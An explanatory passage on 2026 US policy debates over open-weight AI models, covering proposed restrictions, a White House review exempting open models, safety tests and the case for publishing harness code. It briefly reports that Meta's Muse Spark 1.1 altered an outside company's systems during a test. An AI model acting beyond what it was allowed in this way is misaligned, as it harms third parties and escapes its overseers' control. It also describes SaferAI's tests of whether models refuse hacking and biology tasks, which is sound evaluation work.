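In the summer of 2026, some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, in response to allegations that Chinese developers had trained on the outputs of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. On July 24, Miller (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that the two companies, Meta and more than 20 others had urged the government not to restrict open models broadly. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this because it sells chips used to run such models.

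In August the White House settled on a voluntary review of new models before release. The review covers only closed American models with leading cyber abilities, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

MacCarthy thinks the exemption makes no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a test, and he argues that Meta's plan to publish the weights of the model's successor is no reason to test the successor less. The exemption is especially odd because it covers the releases that nobody can reverse. Even without the exemption, a review of American models alone would miss most of the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese.

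Critics of open release emphasise that a developer can't recall weights or see how people use them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. People can get around closed models' safeguards too, but the developer can then repair them for everyone. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos also doubts that open models help defenders as much as attackers, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a criminal group can.

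Supporters of open-weight models value some of the same features that worry critics. A hospital or law firm that runs its own model doesn't have to send confidential text to a provider, but that also means no provider can notice misuse. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) share the critics' concerns but write that open weights enable research and broaden access to powerful tools. MacCarthy wants safety reviews but agrees that open models promote competition because businesses can adapt them cheaply. Security teams can also use open models for defence when closed models refuse, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after its breach.

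The June order strengthened the case for independence from foreign suppliers by cutting off customers around the world in one evening. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease, without needing a signal or anyone's permission. Within the US, some people worry more about dependence on China. Just Security published an argument that shutting down American open-weight development would push other countries towards Chinese models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the US to develop safer open-weight models instead.

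Uren thinks it is impossible to keep dangerous models from attackers and that governments should focus on improving security. This seems right for models that are already public. For new models, even a few months' delay can help if defenders get early access and fix flaws quickly, and developers can arrange this without a permanent ban.

### Why harness code is a different case

The arguments against releasing model weights apply less strongly to harness code, except that nobody can recall either one once it is published. Training a leading model costs far more than a small group can afford, so withholding the weights can deny that group the model's abilities. But a programmer can write a basic harness in a few hundred lines, and a capable model usually does about as well in one working harness as in another. Withholding a general-purpose harness would delay an attacker much less than withholding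 the weights.

When an open harness runs a closed model, the model's provider can still supervise its use. Publishing the code also lets users check what data a harness sends and fix it if it works poorly with their model, as Mavrin did for gpt-oss. The case for restraint is stronger for harnesses built for attacks, such as PentAGI, because they package methods that a beginner might not know. But security teams use such tools to test their own systems, and some are already public.

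US law may also treat code and weights differently. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, though this doesn't rule out all regulation of code. Weights are long lists of numbers that people can't read in the same way. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.
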